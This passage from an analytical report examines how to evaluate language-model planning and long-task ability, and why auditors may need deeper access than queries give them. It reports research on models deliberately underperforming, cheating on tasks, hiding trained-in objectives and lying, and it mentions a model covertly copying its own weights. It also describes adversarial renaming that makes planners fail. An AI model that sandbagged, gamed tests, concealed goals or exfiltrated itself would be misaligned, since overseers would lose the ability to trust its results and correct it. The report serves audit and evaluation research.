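The totals also don't show the large differences between domains. GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks in a domain where a worker collects spanners to tighten nuts at a gate, while LAMA solved 15. In a domain with teams of planetary rovers, GPT-5 solved 14 and LAMA solved 34. LAMA did better than GPT-5 in five of the eight domains, although their totals differed by only one task.

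Language models also need far more hardware than LAMA, which ran on one processor core. DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. This difference matters much more to someone choosing software for a delivery company than to someone who wants to know whether a model could plan an attack.

Google has since released Gemini 4 and OpenAI GPT-6.2, so these scores are only a minimum for what the best models can now do. They also apply only to formal planning. Most long jobs, such as repairing a large program, have no equivalent of VAL, and whether tests of those jobs still work is a separate dispute.

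### What replacing the names isolates

A model might solve the truck problem partly by using what it learned about trucks in training. To find out how much this helps, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, as Valmeekam and colleagues had done before them. "Drive" might become "xqv7" and "truck" "k2pf". The preconditions and effects stay the same, so a classical planner solves as many tasks as before, but a language model can no longer use the fact that packages go inside trucks.

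All the language models did worse when random names replaced meaningful ones. The total fell by 41% for DeepSeek R1 and 26% for GPT-5, but by only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the study.

The effect was also uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the disguised tasks in four of the eight domains, and solved 28 Blocksworld (block-stacking) tasks instead of 21. It used many more reasoning tokens there, which may have helped. Chance may also explain some of the difference, because each model had only one attempt at each task.

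Misleading words do far more damage than meaningless random strings. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that would make another model's plans fail, rewarding it for each failure. A conventional solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution. In one task, an agent had to pick up a key and unlock a door. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 83% of the time with ordinary names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the invented vocabulary. The corresponding rates for OpenAI's o4-mini were 93%, 57% and 16%.

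When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the misleading names back into sensible ones, it recovered most of the meanings, and it planned well once it had the translated task. The models had therefore not simply failed to understand the words. DeepSeek-R1 also did better when it could take one action at a time and see the result, succeeding in 53% of the key-and-door tasks despite the misleading names.

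Obadinma and Zhu conclude that models' ability to plan with arbitrary symbols is fragile. This seems fair for the models they tested, which all date from 2025, but their test also measures how well a model can ignore what words normally mean. If "lift" means "drop" and "key" means "wall", people would probably make more mistakes too. Random strings avoid that problem because they have no usual meaning to ignore. They test whether a model can plan without helpful names, but not how well it plans with misleading ones.

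### Contamination and secret training data

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. Developers keep their training data secret, so an outsider can only infer contamination from how a model behaves. Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks for this reason. They say they can't guarantee that the tasks appear nowhere online, but they think the models are unlikely to have seen them.

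A model given a new task can't recall a finished plan, but it can still recall a method. Researchers have written about Blocksworld for decades, and a simple recipe solves it: put every block on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block, so even the largest task in the study, with 477 blocks, needs no more than 1,908. A model that had learned this recipe could pass without searching for a plan. People plan by recipe too, and the ability is useful, but it wouldn't help with an unfamiliar kind of problem.

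Random names should make a recipe harder to apply, because the model must first identify the puzzle. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini's reasoning correctly identified four of the disguised domains. So the random names removed the clues that words give, but not always the benefit of earlier exposure to the puzzle. A stricter test would need unpublished domains.

Corrêa and colleagues describe Gemini as exposing its reasoning tokens, but they almost certainly saw only summaries. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for developers, confirms that the interface returns only summaries and a count of the tokens used. Even Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, used the public interface and got only summaries. A summary could leave out the point where Gemini recognised a domain, so the model may have recognised more than four. Even the full text might not be a faithful record of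 how the model found its plan.

Bohnet and colleagues disguised their problems more thoroughly by rewriting Blocksworld as a puzzle about attaching and detaching points in a network, with no mention of blocks, towers or a table. Gemini 3 Pro could still find shortest plans, but it began to fail at about 90 target blocks and failed consistently above 150. With the ordinary version, it found shortest plans for more than 100 blocks. This is better evidence of general ability than results with random names, although the disguised puzzle still had the same structure as a famous one.

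Practice on similar problems can also raise a score, even if no test questions have leaked. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 30 billion parameters on 300 planning problems they had generated. On a separate test of travel planning, the model's share of fully correct plans rose from 29% to 47%. If a developer did the same, an outsider would need its training records to find out how much of the higher score came from practice.

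### Any valid plan or the shortest one

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so one that sent the truck from Paris to London by way of Rome could still pass. Detours take extra time and money, and in a covert operation each extra step adds to the risk of discovery.

Bohnet and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plan. They built Blocksworld problems in which the minimum number of actions follows from a formula. If a problem has $k$ target blocks, and $d_i$ other blocks lie on top of target $i$, the shortest plan has

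$$C = 2\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i + 2(k-1)$$

actions. Every block in the way takes two actions to remove, and every target except the bottom one takes two actions to put in place. In one of their problems, the two targets had seven and three blocks on top of them, so the shortest plan had $2(7+3)+2 = 22$ actions.

Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks, while both classical planners in the comparison performed poorly beyond about 25. One of those planners guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, but it had only 60 seconds, so the comparison is less impressive than it sounds.

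In the standard version of the test with many targets, Gemini solved about 58% of the problems and found a shortest plan for only 21%. When each tower held two targets, it still solved about 58%, but the share of shortest plans fell to 10% and the valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. These results fall short of the paper's headline claim that the model tracks the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". The model does best when a problem splits into separate jobs that it can do one after another. Bohnet and colleagues left more tangled arrangements of targets to future work, so their results don't show how often Gemini would find a shortest plan in other kinds of problem.

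With ordinary access to the model, Bohnet and colleagues found that its successful plans used about 47 reasoning tokens per step, however long the plan was. They take this as evidence that the model works through the problem one step at a time. They couldn't tell whether it also holds an internal map of the towers, and say that finding out would require access to its internal activity.

### Whether one score can stand for planning

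Two benchmarks from 2026 rank two leading models in opposite order on planning. PlanningBench has 467 practical problems, such as drawing up staff rotas and allocating materials, each with a checklist of requirements. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 satisfied every requirement in 63% of problems at its highest effort setting and 58% at medium, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 53%.

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of 26 disaster-response tools, such as flood prediction and damage assessment, and asked them to combine the tools into a working sequence of up to nine steps. It tested five prompting methods on 233 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 with all five methods.

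Some of the disagreement may come from how each test scores plans. PlanningBench uses another language model to judge answers against the checklist, and that model can make mistakes that VAL can't. The judge was an open model from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5.4, and language models may be lenient towards writing like their own. DisasterBench needs no judge, but a plan must exactly match a single reference plan, so other plans that would work are marked as failures. Experts checked that each reference plan fitted its task, which makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

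Scores can look much higher when they count individual requirements met instead of problems fully solved. GPT-5.4 met 92% of the individual requirements in PlanningBench but fully solved 63% of the problems. A hospital rota that meets nine out of ten requirements but puts one nurse on two wards at once is unusable. GPT-5.4 fully solved only 40% of the problems with at least 15 requirements. About two-thirds of its failures came from wrong calculations or assignments, so the score depends on accurate arithmetic as well as planning.

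The prompting method can matter as much as the choice of model. The table gives the percentage of DisasterBench tasks that four models solved with each method.

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the whole plan at once | 68 | 54 | 58 | 46 |
| Reason first, then write the plan | 73 | 62 | 36 | 61 |
| Compare several candidate plans and keep the best | 73 | 62 | 50 | 59 |
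| Explore many possible plans by tree search | 72 | 66 | 34 | 43 |
| Alternate between reasoning and choosing a tool | 70 | 64 | 62 | 66 |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, tied with GPT-5.4 when each used its best method, but was 23 points behind when both used the tree search. Testing every model with the same method would have been fair in one sense, but the ranking would still have depended on the method.

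DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 36% is particularly misleading because a reader who saw only that number would blame the model's planning. Asking the model to reason first cut its score by 22 points, mostly because it then made more mistakes filling in the inputs and outputs of each tool. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with software that enforced the required format, and concluded that the long reasoning had interfered with the model's formatting, not its ability to think the task through.

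These results strengthen the case for black-box tests in one way, because outsiders can try many prompts and harnesses without permission and publish exactly what they did. They also weaken it, because any single score from such a test depends on the prompt and harness as well as the model.

### Evidence for two planning abilities

The problem may not be limited to prompts, because "planning" may not be a single ability even within formal problems. Huang and colleagues studied this with ACPBench-Hard, a harder successor to ACPBench. It has 1,040 questions, 130 on each of eight skills. Some questions concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what an action will change. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as whether a goal can ever be reached, or which facts must become true in every plan that reaches it. In the truck problem, for example, every plan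 that gets the package to London puts it in the truck at some point.

The researchers borrowed a method from educational testing. Suppose first that planning is one ability. Model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$, question $j$ has difficulty $b_j$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\sigma(\theta_i - b_j)$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Now suppose that there are two abilities and that a question requires both. The chance of a correct answer becomes

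$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2}).$$

Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 0.95 and 0.1, the model answers correctly less than 10% of the time.

The version with two abilities fitted the answers best after a penalty for its extra complexity, though it only raised the share of unseen answers predicted correctly from 84.7% to 86.1%. The effects of model size and longer reasoning on the two abilities are more persuasive. Both improved what Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning (working out what each action requires and changes) but barely improved structural enumeration (working out what can and can't be reached across the whole problem). For seven of the eight models that could properly use an agent harness with files for notes, it was no better overall than ordinary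 reasoning.

The format of the question could hide this weakness. Models got 3% right when they had to write their own answers about which actions could ever become possible, but 63% when they only had to judge a proposed answer true or false. Although guessing would get about 50% on the true-or-false version, a reader who saw only the 63% might mistake a nearly complete failure for moderate competence.

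Huang and colleagues also tried to locate the difficulty, and found that the largest Qwen3.5 model they tested was much better at using information about what could be reached than at working it out. The model scored 57% on questions about whether a goal was reachable. It scored 70% when they gave it a complete and correct list of what could be reached, but 35% when it had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in the program.

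A high score for writing valid plans wouldn't reveal this problem. A planner needs to find only one route to the goal, but showing that a goal is unreachable requires ruling out every route. VAL, which checks whether a given plan works, can't confirm that no plan exists.

It is unclear whether frontier models share the weakness. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues didn't test proprietary systems such as GPT-5.5. An ability that stays flat up to that size could still improve in much larger models or with different training. Outsiders can find out, because the questions have exact answers and anyone with ordinary access to a model can ask them.

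One experiment by Huang and colleagues required access to the models' internal activity, which they had because the models' weights are public. They trained a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. In 32% of cases the classifier was right and the model was wrong. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, so it may have picked up patterns that the model itself can't use. But in some of these cases the model may have computed the right verdict but failed to output it, and a tester who saw only the outputs would have recorded every error as inability. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google could run the same experiment on GPT-5.4 or Gemini without the company's help.

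## The case that outside evaluators need deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outsiders need more than a model's answers. At the time, every outside audit they knew of for a leading proprietary model had relied on queries, with at most a few documents such as model cards. They thought a weak audit could do harm by leading people to trust a system without good reason. Their argument covers AI systems in general, so how strongly it applies to planning depends on what an evaluator wants to find out.

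### What a failed test leaves open

One argument for deeper access is that evaluators can test only a tiny share of the inputs a language model might receive, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can prove that a fault exists by finding one bad output, but without further assumptions they can't prove that there is none, however many good outputs they see. If a model takes no harmful step in $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such steps is roughly $3/n$. A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a harmful step in about one run out of 333, and that limit applies only to the kind of task in the sample.

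Outputs also don't show which part of a system caused a result. For example, Casper and colleagues note that outsiders can't test safety filters separately from the model. The harness causes the same difficulty on long tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026) includes 12-hour tasks in which an agent may go idle and stop, so a weak harness can end a run that the model could have continued. The paper tested a harness that had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 set a goal at the start and keep it active until they had validated the result. Scores often rose, though not for every task or model.

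*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that elaborate harnesses can lower performance. It also reports that nobody has yet run the controlled comparison needed to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) concludes that scores on long tasks aren't valid for comparing models unless testers disclose the harness.

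A token budget that is too small can also hide an ability. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the computing power an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Tests with a fixed budget will therefore underestimate a model's ability most on the longest tasks, where planning matters most.

One dispute illustrates how hard it is to explain a failure from outputs alone. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models broke down on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution with $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, and the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed the failures to the requirement to write out every move. It reported that several models did very well when asked instead for a program that would solve the puzzle with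 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and that they used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The original researchers replied that the models had failed well within their limits. With eight disks, for example, the first wrong move came at about move 40 of 255.

Those models are long out of date, but more queries of the same kind wouldn't have settled whether they had simply recalled the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi, which is a textbook exercise. Access to their training data would have helped to answer that question.

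### What training, internals and documents add

A model may have an ability that no prompt brings out. Casper and colleagues note that developers train models to withhold harmful abilities, and that further training on a few examples can restore them. An evaluator who suspects that a model can plan better than its score suggests could train it on a few worked examples and test it again. A large improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability, whereas training on hundreds of examples may have taught it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of models built to underperform, while prompting was unreliable. The training also sometimes raised the scores of honest models.

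White-box access also allows stronger attacks. An evaluator can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, instead of trying one change after another. Gradients help a great deal with images, where pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but less with text, which changes a whole token at a time. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, including ones that use reinforcement learning. Obadinma and Zhu used a method of that kind to produce the invented names that ruined the plans of two reasoning models. For planning, the need for gradients is therefore one of the weaker arguments for deeper access.

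Inspecting a model's internal activity could provide evidence that it lacks a tendency, which is hard to get from its outputs. Casper and colleagues imagine a model that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, an evaluator would have good reason to think that the model wasn't adjusting its answers to users' politics. An evaluator could also look for a goal that a model never mentions during a long task, such as copying its own weights. Finding nothing would be only moderately reassuring, because the tools are imperfect.

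A positive result from a classifier wouldn't be conclusive either, because the model may not use the information the classifier detects. An evaluator would need to alter the model's internal activity as well as read it, as Hanna and Ameisen did in their tests of latent planning.

Documents and other outside-the-box material mostly save evaluators time and help them decide what to examine. Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and an evaluator who doesn't have those settings has to start from scratch. Internal test results show what the developer has already checked. When a model fails a long task, the kind of access that would help depends on the suspected cause.

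| Possible reason for failing a long task | How an evaluator could check | What the developer would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tokens | Raise the budget until the score stops rising | Nothing beyond ordinary access, if the evaluator can pay |
| A weak harness | Repeat the test with the developer's harness | The harness, or a full description of it |
| A refusal or safety filter | Repeat the test without them | A helpful-only version and control of the filters |
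| An ability that prompts don't bring out | Train the model on a few worked examples | Fine-tuning |
| Deliberate underperformance | Train on correct answers and examine internal activity | Fine-tuning and white-box access |

Evaluators need to look inside the model only when checking for deliberate underperformance. For ordinary questions about how well a model plans, the case for giving them a good harness, a helpful-only version and fine-tuning access is stronger than the case for full white-box access.

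### Assurance levels for audits

Brundage and colleagues turned the general argument into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on the company's word, and readers can place more confidence in the conclusion. The levels apply to a company's practices as well as its models.

| Level | Length and access | What an audit could detect | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
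|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, chain of thought, token scores, control of filters, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, incident records, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
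| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

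An AAL-1 audit can miss a model's ability to plan over long tasks, because how much of that ability a test reveals depends heavily on elicitation. If an auditor at that level reports no evidence that a model can carry out a long cyberattack, readers should ask what harness and token budget the auditor used before they treat the finding as reassuring.

At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests. For instance, they could repeat part of OpenAI's test on research bugs and find out how many attempts went into the score. They would also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive.

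Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. An audit would lapse when its assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model.

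### Access levels for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues focus more narrowly on the tests that outsiders run for dangerous abilities. They define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by what the developer provides, and match each level to a standard of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
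| Model | Queries before release, helpful-only versions, versions from partway through training, raw chain of thought, control of filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, token probabilities, filter responses | Power to view and change internal activity, gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator chooses |
| Information | System prompt, available tools, broad topics in the training data, the company's statements about its own tests | Detailed test methods, tool configurations, sampling settings | Contents of the datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts, design of the harness |
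| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Confidence | Basic assurance; likely to catch only obvious weaknesses | More targeted and reliable results | Probably the most accurate results |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

The length of access may matter as much as its depth. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When a single run can take 12 hours, a week leaves little time to find a fault in the harness, fix it and start again.

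The access levels don't fit planning perfectly. A direct test of latent planning requires changing a model's internal activity, and it makes sense to reserve that for AL3. But evaluators also don't get the harness design until AL3, although they need it from the start to evaluate long tasks, and the design reveals nothing about the weights. Charnock and colleagues let developers mix levels, so a company could share its harness while keeping everything else at AL1. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for today's companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

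Neither proposal requires a developer to hand over its weights. Evaluators could have "de facto" white-box access, or work at the developer's offices on monitored machines. Charnock and colleagues also propose accounts that expire, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and access limited to what each person's role requires. Casper and colleagues describe auditors developing their tests on a mock model, then submitting them to run on the real one.

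Security measures also have to protect the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can't monitor, since a company that saw the questions could train its next model on them. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system that uses secure areas on Nvidia chips to protect both sides, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

### Experiments that vary access

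Both scales rest on precedents from other industries and on expert judgement. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure the value of access. Cen had earlier co-written the case for black-box access as a minimum.

For each of three audit tasks, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how deeply the probe could access the target model, how many queries it could use and how large it was, and ran every combination 64 times. If a probe with little access and many queries did as well as one with deep access and few queries, more queries could substitute for deeper access.

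The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers, each of which made a yes-or-no prediction from five inputs. The probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups,

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\right|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction and $A$ marks the group. Given a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and anyone with enough outputs can calculate it.

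In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer received a query and returned the classifier's answer to a different one. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and measured how well a probe separated manipulated answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. Averaged over all query and size settings, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the average by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The probe needed this deeper access to do better than guessing, but even with all of it, the average was only about 0.69.

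The lie-detection task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe received a question and a reply and predicted whether the model was lying. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output improved the probe's score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 example conversations, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. With that layer and 3,000 conversations, it scored 0.98.

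Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text. With full access and the most data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, and for one kind, deeper access made detection worse. An auditor looking for deception in a frontier model would have no labelled examples of the lies that matter most, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how well probes would work in an audit.

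None of the three tasks measured planning, and two used classifiers far simpler than any language model. The deepest access Goyal and colleagues tested was to internal activity. They didn't test access to fine-tuning, training data, harnesses or logs, which could help most with long tasks. "Computing power" meant the size of the probe, not the number of tokens a model could use on a problem.

Some of this reasoning may apply to planning. A plan's validity, like the fairness gap, is a property of the output, so more test problems should help more than deeper access. The manipulation result applies less well, because a yes-or-no answer contains almost no trace of the question behind it, whereas a plan for a different delivery problem would usually fail the validator. A hidden plan is closer to a lie, and the experiments suggest that a little internal access could help a lot in detecting hidden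 plans, at least for familiar kinds of deception.

### Contests to find hidden behaviour

Researchers have also compared levels of access through auditing games, in which one group hides something in a model and other teams try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found it, while the team with only black-box access did not.

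This game is the most direct evidence for deeper access, but only one team had to work from queries alone. The successful team received both the weights and the training data, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered. If it succeeded mainly because of the data, the game supports giving evaluators access to records more than access to the model's internals.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison and got a less favourable result. They took 56 versions of an open model, each trained to have and conceal one of 14 behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests. An automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to identify the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. No white-box tool did as well. No tool of either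 kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the models hardest to audit.

The white-box tools sometimes helped. One raised the investigator's success at spotting hostility to AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, although two black-box tools reached 15. Sheshadri and colleagues think the investigator was part of the problem, because it often failed to use good evidence it had. A stronger investigator might get more from the same tools. The successful black-box tools required control over the exact text the target received, which an ordinary chat product doesn't offer.

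Queries can be enough to audit much simpler systems. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra audit models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Using queries alone, it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also examined two neural networks with access to their weights, which barely improved its description of them. But these models had only 25 inputs, so an auditor could explore them far more thoroughly than it could explore a language model that plans over thousands of steps.

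### Objections to deeper access

Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for checking whether a plan works, but much less convincing for finding out why a plan failed or whether a model was performing below its ability.

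Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge between them. Casper and colleagues answer that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk, because rivals regularly try to recruit them. They also admit that some harmless-looking requests could let an evaluator reconstruct the weights, and that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem. They suggest a procedure for developers to challenge particular requests and have someone else rule on them.

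Deeper access could also help an attacker. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack, and a leaked fine-tuning dataset could show others how to remove a model's safeguards. Expiring accounts and activity logs reduce these dangers but don't remove them.

Privacy is hardest to protect in the records that would be most useful for judging long tasks. Months of logs from real work can contain customers' code, messages and personal details. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, which could easily leave out the failures and recoveries the auditor most needs to see.

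The fees in Brundage and colleagues' estimates are small for a leading AI company, but staff time and delay may cost more. A model can change during a 20-day test, so the evaluators may examine a different version from the one the company releases. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a company could release its next model before the auditors finish. Auditors could save time by continuing to work with a company between releases, since its records and procedures change more slowly than its models.

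Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues say a lead auditor shouldn't own shares in the company under audit, but many frontier AI experts hold such shares. Other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. With so few frontier developers to audit, a specialist firm could hardly stay below that level.

Goyal and colleagues describe the resulting choice as between a few evaluators embedded in companies with deep access and many independent evaluators with less access. Embedded evaluators could read logs and run the developer's harness. But if the same few teams tested every leading model with their own harness, one flaw in that harness could lower every score. Independent testers with ordinary accounts could expose the flaw by getting a better result from the public version of a model.

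## Whether tests of long tasks still measure what models can do

No validator exists for jobs such as a week of software repair, so outsiders measure long-task execution by giving models work that people have already done and testing the results automatically. The best-known tests come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR needs little more than ordinary access to run them, so these tests are the main support for the view that outputs alone can show what a model can do on long tasks. During 2026, much of METR's task suite became too easy for the strongest models, and one model cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on a score.

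### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses ability as a length of human work, because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to relate to real work. For example, a score of 70% means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. When it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.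 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of tasks with estimated times at 29%.

METR then tries out harnesses on a small practice set, chooses one, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. The runs should take about a day, but with breakdowns and repairs the process usually lasts at least a week or two.

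Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian give the formula with an intercept and a slope. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematics problems, rewrites it so that the horizon itself appears:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \beta\left(\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 t\right)$$

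Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $p(t)$ is the model's predicted chance of success, and $\beta$ is a positive number that determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h_{50}$, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon.

In December 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. These two figures fix the whole curve. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

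$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(289/27)} \approx \frac{1.386}{3.42} \approx 0.405.$$

Doubling the time a task takes a human therefore multiplies the model's odds of success by $e^{-0.405}$, or about two-thirds. The table shows this curve's predictions for tasks of different lengths. For comparison, the last column shows predictions for a model with the same 50% horizon but a constant failure rate per minute of human work, much like a planner with a fixed chance of error at each step.

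| Human time for the task | Chance of success on the logistic curve | Chance of success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

The 80% horizon deserves less trust than the 50% one. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (January 2026), explained that the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't got worse at anything. Horizons at higher success rates deserve even less trust. At 99%, the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

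### How much of the time horizon is planning

METR's definition of a long task almost requires a plan. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical multi-hour task under this definition is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault. Choosing the next step depends on remembering what has already been tried, so a model that loses track of its earlier work will probably fail.

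The time a person needs for a task measures its difficulty, not the length of the model's plan. METR notes that models usually finish much faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. They look up fewer facts and often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages. A task might take a person four hours mostly because they have to read unfamiliar documentation that the model already knows. A model that succeeded would get credit for a four-hour task after very little planning.

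The tasks also leave out some of the planning that real jobs require. They have clear instructions and a definite test of success, so the model doesn't have to work out what its employer wants or decide when the work is good enough. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project. In the original study, models did worse on messier tasks.

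Whether a model succeeds depends largely on which task it gets, even among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that included its horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Extra attempts therefore help less than they would if every failure were a chance slip in carrying out a sound plan.

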